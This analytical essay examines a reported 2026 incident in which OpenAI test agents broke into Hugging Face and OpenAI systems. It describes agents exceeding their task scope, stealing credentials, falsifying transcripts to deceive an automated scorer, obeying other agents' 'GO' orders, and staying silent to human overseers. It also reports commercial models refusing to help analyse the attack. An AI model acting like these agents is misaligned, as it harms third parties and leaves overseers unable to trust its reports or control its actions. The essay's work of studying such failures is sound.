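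The post-mortem named Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the commercial models that had refused to help Hugging Face analyze the attack. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the post-mortem, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things", because it had run every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result.

OpenAI updated its post on July 28 and 29, placing the updates above the original text. It now described the "pre-release" model as an internal prototype it had never meant to release, and named the software product whose flaw had let the models reach the internet. It also disclosed that the models had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. In the second update, it named CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research as the outside reviewers.

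On August 5, two OpenAI employees, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, spoke at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. SC Media (2026) reported their disclosure that the agents had coordinated through an internal message board and that a similar incident had occurred inside OpenAI days before the breach. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed in early July that it had fixed the problem. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) used the video of the talk to work out a chronology that begins with a training run on May 7. The headline of Forlini (2026), *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, shows how much the story had grown since OpenAI's first post.

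OpenAI published its technical report and a shorter blog post on August 26. The damage now looked greater than Hugging Face's first statement had suggested. The agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for the company's databases, cloud accounts and messaging platform. They had also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI's network. The outside researchers' account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concentrates on how the agents reasoned and worked together.

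### The claims that changed

| Subject | Early account | Later account | Likeliest reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Hugging Face, July 16: an unknown model | OpenAI, July 21: its own models under test | New evidence |
| Motive | OpenAI, July 21: to obtain test solutions | Wijk and colleagues: mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so as to fool it | New evidence, then emphasis |
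| Detection | OpenAI, July 21: its security team discovered the activity | OpenAI, August 26: an alert on July 19 about its own network, linked to Hugging Face on July 20 | Choice of wording |
| Earlier warnings | OpenAI, July: none mentioned | OpenAI, August 26: related activity since spring and an alert on June 27 | Omission, at least in part |
| Scale | Hugging Face's post-mortem, quoted by Schneier: "the agent" | Wijk and colleagues: about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 in the attack | New evidence for the numbers; omission of the board |
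| Main model | OpenAI, July 21: a "pre-release model" | OpenAI, July 28: an internal prototype, never meant for release | Choice of wording |
| Other services | OpenAI, July 21: none mentioned | OpenAI, July 28: four accounts on four services | Probably new evidence |

The change in the stated motive most affects how people understand the agents. In July, both companies described a theft of answers. Hugging Face qualified this with "as far as we were able to infer", but Platformer and others repeated it as fact.

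Wijk and colleagues found that the agents on the message board had worked out within hours how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But the agents had read ExploitGym's published paper and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. They went to Hugging Face largely to look for records of other ExploitGym runs that might reveal how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had and received full marks.

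The files the agents took fit both motives, since someone looking for answers and someone studying the scorer would download much the same datasets. Only the agents' recorded reasoning could show which motive they had. Hugging Face did not have those records, so its mistake is understandable. OpenAI had them, but some run to millions of words or word fragments, and it published its first statement one day after connecting its agents to the breach. OpenAI probably made a reasonable guess and stated it too confidently.

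That excuse is weaker for what OpenAI published in August. Its technical report still said that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", and gave Hugging Face as an example of an attempt to steal a solution. Its blog post of the same day called looking up solutions "a primary driver" of the incident. Further down, the post explained that most agents already had the correct answer, and that many kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed about the scorer. OpenAI therefore knew about both motives and put the more familiar one first. Looking up answers is an ordinary form of cheating in AI tests. Breaking into another company to learn how to deceive a scorer suggests that a model will work hard to defeat oversight, which is more worrying for a developer that relies on automated checks.

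The new account of the motive has its own weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues wrote only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by interest in the scorer. They had too many logs to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They warned that these agents made errors and might have described the attackers too charitably. OpenAI's blog post supports their finding but isn't fully independent, because OpenAI drew partly on their investigation.

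The two August reports are also hard to reconcile on concealment. OpenAI wrote that none of the agents' attempts to falsify records of their actions had "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, although every case they noticed was a small and obvious test. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use different logs from the transcripts the researchers received, but OpenAI did not explain this in its report. Wijk and colleagues had not seen that report before publication, so they could not raise the question in theirs. They agreed with OpenAI that the agents were mostly trying to deceive the automated scorer rather than people.

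### Detection and the earlier warnings

OpenAI's first post described how a model gained access to Hugging Face's servers. The next sentence read: "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally." Most readers would take this to mean that OpenAI had caught its models attacking Hugging Face.

The technical report gives a different account, in which the alert of July 19 concerned unusual activity in OpenAI's own network, where agents were carrying out a separate intrusion. Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected it with Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and that it had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

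The sentence in the first post is partly true, because OpenAI's security team did discover the intrusion into OpenAI by itself. But the two companies discovered the link to Hugging Face together, four days after Hugging Face had gone public. New evidence cannot explain the change in OpenAI's account, because its staff had been through those events in the two days before the company published its post. The difference also matters for judging OpenAI's controls, because Hugging Face had shut the agents out by July 13, while they were still active inside OpenAI six days later.

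On July 21 OpenAI described its test environment as "highly isolated". About two weeks earlier, its responders had found that agents had taken administrator control of a service in that environment. OpenAI repaired the service, reported the flaw to the software's maker on July 6, and resumed testing on July 7. It made none of this public in July. The company may have regarded the matter as closed, since the agents later used a different flaw to get out. Still, the information would have helped readers judge how isolated the environment had been.

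Some OpenAI staff also knew of the other early signs, but the people who wrote the first post may not have. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for responding to the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what communication between the agents meant. But the people who investigated the June 27 alert had already traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and to agents using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. This is much like the incubation period in Turner's account of disasters, when the warnings exist but nobody with the authority to act puts them together. OpenAI did not report how many similar alerts the on-call staff handled that month or how many turned out not to matter, which one would also need to know to judge them fairly.

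By August 26 OpenAI certainly knew about the alert, but it was inconsistent about how prominently to report it. The body of the technical report mentions the alert, but the table of key events at the end and the blog post omit it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* put it near the top. The first event in OpenAI's table, an agent writing a file to the shared service on April 20, is also missing from the body of the report, which begins its account on May 8. The outside researchers could not resolve these discrepancies because OpenAI had limited their investigation to the period starting June 26.

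OpenAI's two documents also differ by one word. In the technical report, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the blog post, they "should have". Only the blog post's wording admits a failure. OpenAI gave no reason for the difference, and different writers may simply have chosen different words. But the company also had legal reasons to be careful with its wording. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it earlier that week, according to Axios, and OpenAI wrote in the technical report that CrowdStrike was among the experts assisting its outside counsel.

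### How many agents, and which models

Hugging Face mostly wrote about a single agent, which was natural because it saw the attack as a stream of commands coming through a few outside accounts and machines. In July, OpenAI wrote about "models" without saying how many there were or mentioning that they had communicated.

Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the unsanctioned message board, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched for its ExploitGym tests. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files from July 8 to July 13. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing joined it quickly. OpenAI referred to an "agent collective" in its own report but did not count the members.

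Nobody could have given these numbers on July 21, because Wijk and colleagues had to sort about 1.2 million entries from the board and trace messages back to the agents that had written them. But in the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and OpenAI told the researchers that it had copied the board's contents that day. So OpenAI probably knew when it wrote its first post that the agents had been communicating, even if it did not yet know how much this had contributed to the attack. The public learned about the board two weeks later, at Black Hat.

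This omission affected the early debate. A single very capable agent and several hundred cooperating agents pose different problems for a company that tests models, because limiting what each agent can do may not limit what a group can do. In July, Schulman and Greenblatt both asked whether agents had influenced one another or colluded, and OpenAI left the question open at the time.

OpenAI also changed how it described the main model. On July 21 it called the model "pre-release", which suggests a coming product, and "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol. A week later it called the model a prototype for internal research. OpenAI presumably knew its plans for the model on both dates, so the first description was probably careless or at least poorly chosen. By August OpenAI was describing the model as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol. This sounds less impressive but does not contradict the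 earlier comparison, because models of similar size can differ greatly in capability.

The July 28 update contained another carefully limited sentence, that "no models planned for upcoming release were involved in exploiting Hugging Face". The technical report later disclosed that a different model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra, had regained administrator access to the shared service inside OpenAI on July 19. OpenAI did not plan to release that model either, and had trained it differently from Astra. The July sentence was therefore accurate, but it covered only Hugging Face, so customers waiting for Astra could not learn from it that a closely related model had attacked OpenAI's own systems.

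### What Fortune found missing

The Fortune article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) listed what OpenAI's technical report still lacked. OpenAI left out the prompt its researchers gave the agents and did not respond when Fortune asked about it. Fortune also found no code in the report, unlike in Hugging Face's post-mortem, and none of the chilling messages between agents that OpenAI's staff had shown at Black Hat. The report does quote one short message, a May 12 request for a missing file, and gives a hypothetical example of another.

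Some of this was available elsewhere the same day. OpenAI's blog post quoted several of the agents' messages and passages of their reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues printed many more. They also summarized the instructions, which told each agent to use one specified weakness in its target and warned that any other approach would fail. The summary makes it harder to argue that the agents simply misunderstood what OpenAI wanted, although the exact wording of a prompt can greatly affect how a model behaves.

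OpenAI also left out the on-call staff's reasons for letting the test continue on June 27. It promised clearer rules about who can stop a test and when, but readers cannot tell whether the old rules were unclear or someone misapplied them. OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and testing, so it may later explain the decision.

### How corrections reach readers

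Hugging Face disclosed the breach first because it knew first. OpenAI would probably have found the connection anyway, since it came across Hugging Face's credentials in its own investigation. But if Hugging Face had waited, the public might have first heard the whole story from OpenAI, whose models were responsible. OpenAI disclosed its role within about a day of understanding it. It deserves some credit for that speed, but disclosing so quickly also meant publishing an explanation of the agents' behavior before anyone could have read much of their reasoning.

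After that, OpenAI often gave more detail when outsiders were already pressing for it. Reuters reported in July that the company had realized its role only after Hugging Face's disclosure, and OpenAI gave the dates on August 5. On July 28, the day OpenAI disclosed the four accounts, Reuters also reported that agents had got into systems at Modal. The timing does not prove that the press forced either disclosure, because OpenAI had said all along that it would publish more and was notifying the owners of the affected services.

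OpenAI described its July findings as a whole as preliminary, so readers could not tell that the motive was much less certain than, for example, the names of the companies involved. Hugging Face was more helpful in its post-mortem, where it expressed doubt specifically about the inferred motive. Wijk and colleagues still called their answers preliminary after six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, and they explained at length where they might be wrong.

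The two companies also corrected themselves differently. OpenAI put dated updates above its original post and left the old text unchanged, so readers can easily find what changed. But a reader who skips the updates will still see "pre-release model" in the original text, and no update corrects the sentence about the security team. OpenAI also did not list in its August report which of its July claims the new findings had replaced.

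Hugging Face edited its post-mortem after publication to make clear that the agents had breached an application that one of Modal's customers had left unsecured, not Modal itself. Forlini wrote that the company had "quietly updated" the post. The correction was fair to Modal, whose reputation was at stake, but people who had read the earlier version had no reason to reread it.

In September, OpenAI used *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* to acknowledge its largest change of interpretation. It had at first understood the breach "primarily as a security issue", but now attributed the intrusion to models that had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The shift was not entirely sudden, since OpenAI had already written in July that the incident showed a need to strengthen its models' alignment. Few companies say so plainly that they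 have reinterpreted an incident they caused. The new interpretation also changes who in a company has to fix the problem, because a security team can close a network flaw, but misaligned behavior is a matter for the people who train the models.

Corrections rarely reach everyone who heard the first version. By the end of August, legislators had introduced a bill, campaigners had renewed their demands, and many journalists had told readers that the models had hacked Hugging Face to steal test answers. METR and Redwood Research had to explain to Fortune that the agents already had the answers when they attacked. People who formed their opinion in July did not know about the message board, the June alert or the attempts to fool the scorer. Much of that information would have strengthened the case against OpenAI's controls, and some would also have strengthened the case that the models themselves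 were dangerous.

### Disclosures by Anthropic and Meta

In the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios. They may have disclosed this then because the breach gave every developer reason to search its own records, or because it made an admission less damaging, since the public already had a worse case to compare it with. Both reasons could apply to the same company.

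Anthropic's account developed similarly to OpenAI's. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organizations. In September, it published an assessment of four incidents and said one involved misalignment. The first figure counts organizations and the second counts incidents, and a company that keeps looking may well find more, so the larger number does not show that the July disclosure was incomplete.

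OpenAI and Anthropic were both sorting their incidents by cause that month, and both had an interest in the result. A developer that blames a badly configured test takes responsibility for a mistake it can promise to fix, while one that blames misalignment admits that its models may do the same thing elsewhere. Anthropic therefore went against its own interest when it attributed one incident to misalignment. Its decision not to do so for the other three needs more checking, because that conclusion also suited the company better.

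## Engineering failure, misaligned model or publicity: the dispute over the Hugging Face breach

When OpenAI and Anthropic sorted their incidents by cause, they had to decide whether to blame the test or the model. Outsiders had been arguing over the same question since July. Security engineers mostly blamed OpenAI's controls for the Hugging Face breach, while AI safety researchers were more alarmed by what the models had done. Some commentators replied that the agents had behaved as such systems are built to, and others suspected a bid for publicity. Many of them took a position before August 26, when Wijk and colleagues published their findings on the agents' recorded reasoning. Those findings can now be compared with what each explanation would predict.

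### A failure of containment

Dan Guido, Jake Williams and Kate Klonick all blamed OpenAI's controls. The case for that view rests on how ordinary the weaknesses were. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a note for network defenders, described the route from exposed credentials and software flaws to a production database as "a chain any of us would recognize". It advised readers to isolate agents that can run code as strictly as machines on which they deliberately run malware. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer and now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that "very basic engineering practices" could have prevented the breach. The engineer Vivek Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, asked about routine monitoring of network traffic in and out of the sandboxes.

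The evidence for weak controls is strong. Wijk and colleagues thought that the filters OpenAI had switched off would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. On-call staff let the test continue after the alert of June 27. The Decoder reported in July that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behavior to discover that its own models were responsible. Counted from late May, when the agents gained internet access, it took nearly eight weeks. Each agent had its own sandbox, but they all fetched software from one internal service that did not keep its users apart, and they found one another through it.

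The Stack pointed out that, by OpenAI's account, the design of the sandboxes was not at fault, because the models had exploited a flaw in a service that OpenAI had deliberately let them use. But isolation depends on what a sandbox is allowed to reach as well as on its design, so Williams's complaint that OpenAI had built its sandbox wrong is still largely right.

The target was also unusually exposed. Willison (2026) quoted the developer Martin Alderson, who wrote that Hugging Face has "more interfaces than I can count" that run untrusted models and code. According to the writer Venkatesh Rao, Khlaaf made the general point that an attacker's ability can be judged only relative to the security of its target. The breach is therefore weaker evidence of what the agents could do to, say, a bank.

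Poor containment explains how the agents were able to reach Hugging Face, but not why about 700 of them attacked it. Most employees could misuse some system at work, and if hundreds did, their company would want to know why they did it as well as how they got access.

### Misalignment and the warning shot

Klonick reported that Andrea Miotti of ControlAI compared frontier models to biological weapons. Fortune (2026) recalled that some experts had expected policymakers to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", and asked whether the breach was that event. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, gave the most specific warning. In a passage quoted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, she compared the breach with the cheating researchers had seen in AI models six months earlier and wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

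The best argument for misalignment is that the agents recognized the limits of their task and then ignored them. Their instructions were to use one specified weakness in one target program. Wijk and colleagues quote an agent that reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task, though they checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this.

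Ethical reservations occasionally changed what the agents did. One agent called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to delete or reboot Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, a second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first obeyed. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human to what others were doing, but none did.

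The investigators also had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and nobody had time to check the classifications carefully.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
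| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Almost all of this concerns passing a test. The agents pursued a good score, a goal their developer had given them, by means the developer did not want. That is misalignment, but it is far from a wish for power or freedom. Rao makes a useful distinction: the agents clearly planned for themselves and to some extent organized themselves, but nobody has shown that they invented an ultimate goal of their own.

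The agents' tampering with transcripts also supports the misalignment explanation. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) described the agents as trying "to cover their tracks", which suggests they feared being caught by people. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed clear interest in altering their transcripts. But in every case Wijk and colleagues saw, the stated target was the automated scorer, which is less sinister than a plot against OpenAI's staff. It is still a serious problem, because staff would rely on the same transcripts to find out what the agents had done.

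Some of the evidence fits a different diagnosis, that the agents were confused about whom to obey. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to work with other agents in certain cases, so they may have treated messages on the board as instructions. In an example Rao relays from OpenAI's account, an agent had recognized that attacking Hugging Face would be unauthorized. Then another agent posted "GO" with a deadline, and the first one wrote, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and went ahead. An agent that takes orders from the wrong source is misaligned, but teaching it whose orders count may be easier than removing a tendency to cheat. The investigators did not study how the behavior arose in training, so they could not say how much each problem contributed.

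There is less evidence on whether the breach was a warning shot, because that depends on what happens next. Nobody knows what steps lead to a takeover, so Cotra's percentage has no defined scale and is best read as a measure of her alarm. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. Some agents held back from destructive actions, but more than a thousand had seen the misconduct and none reported it, so a company cannot count on one AI to expose another.

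Rao also objected to the way Zvi Mowshowitz fitted the breach to existing theories of AI risk. Mowshowitz had called it "straight up rationalist fiction, except it is real". According to Rao, Mowshowitz took the agents' correct inferences as signs of sophisticated reasoning, and treated their mistaken belief about the scorer in much the same way because a well-designed scorer would have worked as they imagined. A theory supported by both correct and mistaken inferences is hard to test with a single incident. Rao added that trained teamwork, imitation of roles or plain helpfulness could account for the agents' cooperation without the more elaborate explanations.

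### Expected behavior

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, denied that there was any rogue agent. He wrote that getting around internet restrictions and breaking into servers are "exactly the kinds of things these ExploitGym systems are designed to ...", and that the real issue was OpenAI's sloppiness. The technology writer Jon Stokes also thought the behavior was to be expected. Khlaaf came close to this view in a post quoted by Common Dreams, where she blamed "faulty reward functions" and said the AI "was directed and given access to do" the task.

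The claim that the agents simply carried out their assignment fails, because their instructions did not permit the attack and the agents did not think they did. OpenAI asked them to hack a particular program by a particular route, and agents repeatedly wrote that Hugging Face was off limits.

A broader and much stronger version of the argument holds that anyone who trains a model to keep trying, gives it a task it cannot complete and rewards it for the result should expect it to cheat. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks are impossible by the intended method, because it is hard to know in advance whether a weakness can be exploited. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a prototype that OpenAI had made highly persistent. Patel argues that training also rewarded the prototype for using the message board and the internet, since both helped it score higher.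 This is plausible, but he inferred it from OpenAI's chronology.

The impossible tasks cannot be the whole explanation, though. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so thousands probably had impossible tasks, but only about 1,200 used the main message board. The board seems to have mattered a lot, because nearly all the agents already using it soon joined the attack. Cotra also told Patel, in *Ajeya Cotra*, that some agents on the board had tasks that were possible.

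People who call an event predictable should be able to name someone who predicted it. Safety researchers had warned of behavior of this kind for years, so it was foreseeable, but it surprised at least one well-informed skeptic, Patel. Shortly before the August reports, he interviewed Ryan Greenblatt, another of the investigators, and raised several objections to the idea that AI systems could slip out of control by cheating on tests. He doubted that an AI would build an elaborate deception to pass an evaluation, that others with different tasks would join it, and that none of them would give it away. Greenblatt already knew that all of this had happened but was bound to secrecy.

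Predictability is not reassuring either, because a developer that should have expected the attack is more at fault for leaving the route open, and other developers who train persistent models should expect similar behavior from theirs. Platformer made this point about people who dismissed the breach as models imitating the hacker stories in their training data, arguing that if fiction about rogue AI makes models act that way, there is more reason to worry.

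### Causes that depended on one another

Better containment would probably have prevented the breach with the same models, and models that stopped when they saw they were out of bounds would have prevented it despite the weak controls. Fewer agents would have looked for another way if the tasks had been possible. If OpenAI had told them that its scorer checked only the answer, they would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face, since they could already produce the answers. No single cause was enough, as James Reason found of older disasters. Containment failure and misalignment are therefore compatible explanations, and the broader argument from expected behavior partly explains how the misalignment came about.

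These counterfactuals are untested judgments. OpenAI told the investigators that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, so they could not rerun the same agents in a better sandbox or with solvable tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, accounted for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the fuller of the two datasets, so the behavior was not limited to the prototype. The two models' rates of this behavior cannot be compared without the number of agents launched on each.

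The people who favor each explanation still disagree about what to fix first. Haldar would examine the surrounding software closely before blaming misalignment, which makes sense for a laboratory that can isolate its tests from the outside world. That approach helps less once the model is in use, because customers give agents the internet access and passwords they need to do their work. The model's willingness to stay within its instructions then matters much more. The two problems overlap in Haldar's own remedy, which is to keep records of an agent's actions where the agent cannot change them. The agents produced their false entries by tampering with the system that carried out their commands, so a perfectly protected log could still have contained a false result.

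### The claim that OpenAI staged the breach

Some people thought OpenAI had arranged the whole thing. A Bluesky user told Platformer columnist Casey Newton that the story was "basically a marketing pitch for their models". Alderson asked in a headline whether this was a runaway agent or "a very bad marketing stunt". InfoQ (2026) reported a milder suspicion among commentators that calling sandbox escapes and misconfigurations "rogue AI" was hype.

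The claim that OpenAI staged the breach is about as thoroughly refuted as a claim about a company's secret intentions can be. If the breach had been staged, OpenAI would have controlled the timing of the announcement, Hugging Face would have been complicit or unharmed, and independent records would be missing or would contradict the story. But Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI did, and it suffered real damage. Its log of the attack and OpenAI's transcripts, which were recorded separately, show the agents losing access at the same time. OpenAI would also have had to script tens of thousands of messages between agents, including many that made its supervision look very poor.

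Klonick also rejected the claim that the breach was staged. She argued that OpenAI had suffered a real failure and then chosen to "describe its own control failure in the register of awe". Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow that the announcement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", and Johannes Klingebiel read it as blaming the model rather than the company. Newton conceded that OpenAI might benefit from such a description but doubted that any benefit outweighed the risk of having a model it could not control. That answers the staging claim better than it answers Klonick, because by July 21 OpenAI could not undo the breach and could only choose how to describe it.

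OpenAI's first post partly supports her view, since it stressed how capable the models were and left out the earlier warnings. But it also left out the message board, the number of agents and the attempts to deceive the scorer, which would have made the models seem much more remarkable. A company trying mainly to inspire awe would have wanted to include those details if it knew them. The wording seems more typical of people who wanted to limit the damage, had not finished investigating and were used to praising their products.

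### Testing the charge of criti-hype

Klonick calls this pattern "criti-hype", a term she takes from the historian of technology Lee Vinsel. She uses it for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims, so that people who warn about a technology's dangers also advertise its power. For example, a campaigner who says a company's model could end civilization agrees with the company that the model is extraordinary. Klonick extends the charge to the companies themselves, citing executives who signed open letters about extinction while racing to build the technology.

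The idea is useful, but people can apply it to almost anything. If critics treat both a company's reassurances and its admissions of danger as marketing, nothing the company says could count against the charge. Three kinds of evidence would make the charge more than a suspicion.

People who warned about the models' powers in July were open to the charge of depending on company claims, because they had little to go on except statements by OpenAI and Hugging Face. By late August, Cotra was more independent because she had examined the agents' transcripts and messages. But OpenAI had supplied the data, and she and her colleagues feared that the model they used to analyze it had exaggerated how impressive the agents were.

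An alarming statement may help a company's sales, but that is hardly a fault in the warning unless it is exaggerated. SANS Internet Storm Center recommended reading OpenAI's account as marketing until someone independent had corroborated it. This is a good rule because it sets a point at which suspicion should end. SANS also warned against overestimating the models, noting that the strongest solved only about 10 to 20 percent of the tasks in tests such as ExploitGym. But a third or more of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible, so low scores there partly reflect the test.

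The hardest part of the publicity charge to prove is that the warning attracted customers or investors. That would take evidence that those who heard it became keener than those who did not, and none of the people making the charge offered any. The anecdotes are mixed. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, sounded impressed even though his company was the victim, calling it "quite mind-blowing" that the attack had happened autonomously. But Williams thought the breach gave businesses a reason to distrust OpenAI. Semafor's *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) argued more broadly that if models decide on their own to hack companies, "nobody will want to use them". Klingebiel, who distrusted OpenAI's framing, also thought that years of frightening talk by technology executives had produced a public backlash against AI. OpenAI probably did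 describe its failure more flatteringly than it deserved, but it is unproven that this worked as advertising.

### "Escaped", "wanted" and "civilization"

After the August reports, the argument turned to vocabulary. Patel retold the events in what he called plain English, as the rise and fall of three AI "civilizations" inside OpenAI. One ended when the message board was wiped in early July, a second attacked Hugging Face, and a third broke into OpenAI's own systems. He compared the agent that started the main board to Philip of Macedon and its successor to Alexander the Great, and wrote that agents had been "giddy with excitement" and had sacrificed themselves for the collective. The essay spread widely and started a quarrel, mostly over whether such words help people understand what happened, though Gizmodo's *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* treated it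 as a dispute about whether AI could be conscious.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth thought the essay was full of unwarranted anthropomorphism. Haldar agreed and said he would prefer something closer to a plane crash report. Khlaaf wrote that the terms "rogue" and "loss of human control" lead to groupthink, and she told an interviewer that talk of autonomy or intent lets OpenAI escape responsibility while making its products look powerful. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, wrote in the newspaper De Tijd that OpenAI had encouraged the human framing. Gary Marcus and the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Raphaël Millière also criticized this kind of language.

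Patel replied that the behavior was "impossible to make sense of" without concepts like intention and collaboration, and that "collective" was the agents' own word. Mowshowitz defended him. The software engineer Sean Goedecke argued in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* that treating AIs as human-like is the better way to predict what they will do, because they learn from human writing and developers then train them to have a personality.

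A fair test of each word used to describe the agents is whether it helps predict their behavior, and the results differ from word to word. Anyone told that the agents "believed" there was a check on their transcripts could have predicted much of what followed, including the days they spent trying to deceive it and their warnings to newcomers not to look at the answers. It is hard to see what a description without beliefs or goals would have predicted. Even Khlaaf's "faulty reward functions" describes how the agents came to behave this way better than it describes what they would do next.

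Comparing the agents to people worked less well beyond beliefs and goals. A person who feared that an examiner would read the transcript would have hidden incriminating thoughts as well as actions. Wijk and colleagues were somewhat puzzled that the agents falsified their actions but did not try to disguise their reasoning. Among 1,200 people, some would probably have left the work to others, and someone would probably have revealed the conspiracy. The investigators saw no free riding among the agents, and none of the agents revealed it. Patel's doubt that such a conspiracy could stay secret was mistaken, and came from thinking of the agents as people.

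The word "sacrifice" is partly accurate. Some agents risked their own tasks in experiments that could benefit only others. Many of them thought they had already failed because they had seen an answer they were not supposed to have, so they had little to lose. But one still had a large budget left and wrote that its own prospects, "maybe already near zero", made the sacrifice rational. Another agent invented one of these experiments but dropped a riskier version when its own turn came. Cotra said it "chickened out", which suggests fear, but there is no evidence that the agent felt any. In its recorded reasoning, it estimated the chance of ruining its own task and concluded that the others would learn too little to justify the risk.

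Rao, in an essay he labels as AI-assisted, thinks comparisons can suggest more than the facts support. The agents did pass knowledge to their successors, which resembles inheritance, but calling them a civilization also suggests loyalty, mortality and ambition, none of which follows from that resemblance. He applies the same criticism to skeptics, who conclude from ordinary software flaws that the incident was ordinary and overlook the coordination. The word "escaped" has a similar, smaller problem. It implies that the agents outwitted secure containment, when they got out through a service they had permission to use. "Reached the internet" describes the same event without assigning credit or blame.

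The charge that human terms excuse the company is plausible for a press release but weak as a general rule. Patel used the most colorful language, yet he also called OpenAI's scorer lazy and complained that nobody independent had investigated the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Newton had once avoided human terms for the reason Khlaaf gives, that attributing intent to models might absolve the people who build them. He came to think that AI companies are responsible for their models' behavior but do not fully control it, and that the breach demonstrated both. Mechanical language can also excuse a company, because saying that the agents did what they were designed to do makes a violation of their instructions sound like normal operation.

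The agents' wording is weaker evidence than Patel suggests, because a model trained on human writing will produce "OH MY GOD!" at a discovery whether or not anything in it resembles excitement. To test whether such words affect what an agent does, Rao proposes changing the agent's written reasoning, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether its later actions change. When one agent read "GO" as authorization, its stated view of the attack changed and its behavior followed. This suggests that the words do matter, but a single episode can't replace the experiment.

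## Blame placed on users, operators and rogue employees

Talk of rogue agents can shift blame from a company to its machine. In other disputes over automated systems, companies, police and reporters have blamed a person, such as a driver, a customer or an unnamed employee. Sometimes that person is at fault, so these claims need the same checking as any other explanation.

### The moral crumple zone

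*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, its operators often take the blame for something they only partly controlled. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. With automated systems, the operators protect the technology's reputation instead, and this can happen without anyone planning it.

One of her two main cases is Three Mile Island. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming it "primarily on human error". Operators had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But they had no direct gauge of the water level in a crucial tank and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and so misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging pipe that started the trouble, and had kept the reactor running.

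Her other case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. Lowering the nose would have saved it, but at very steep angles the computer rejected its readings and silenced the stall warning, which came back whenever a pilot lowered the nose. Airbus had begun replacing sensors of that type but had not reached this aircraft. French investigators listed several causes, while American news outlets led with the pilots' mistakes. Under certification rules, too, a failed handover could only be the pilot's failure, because regulators counted an autopilot as working correctly if it gave the pilot a specified time to take over.

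Elish expects moral crumple zones, in which operators take the blame, mainly in the first days after a highly publicized accident. She bases this limit on the case of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s. The press blamed the computer, not the technicians, who could not have seen the fault. By the time the public heard about it, months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer. Her argument concerns public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States. She leaves legal liability aside and doesn't claim that operators are innocent.

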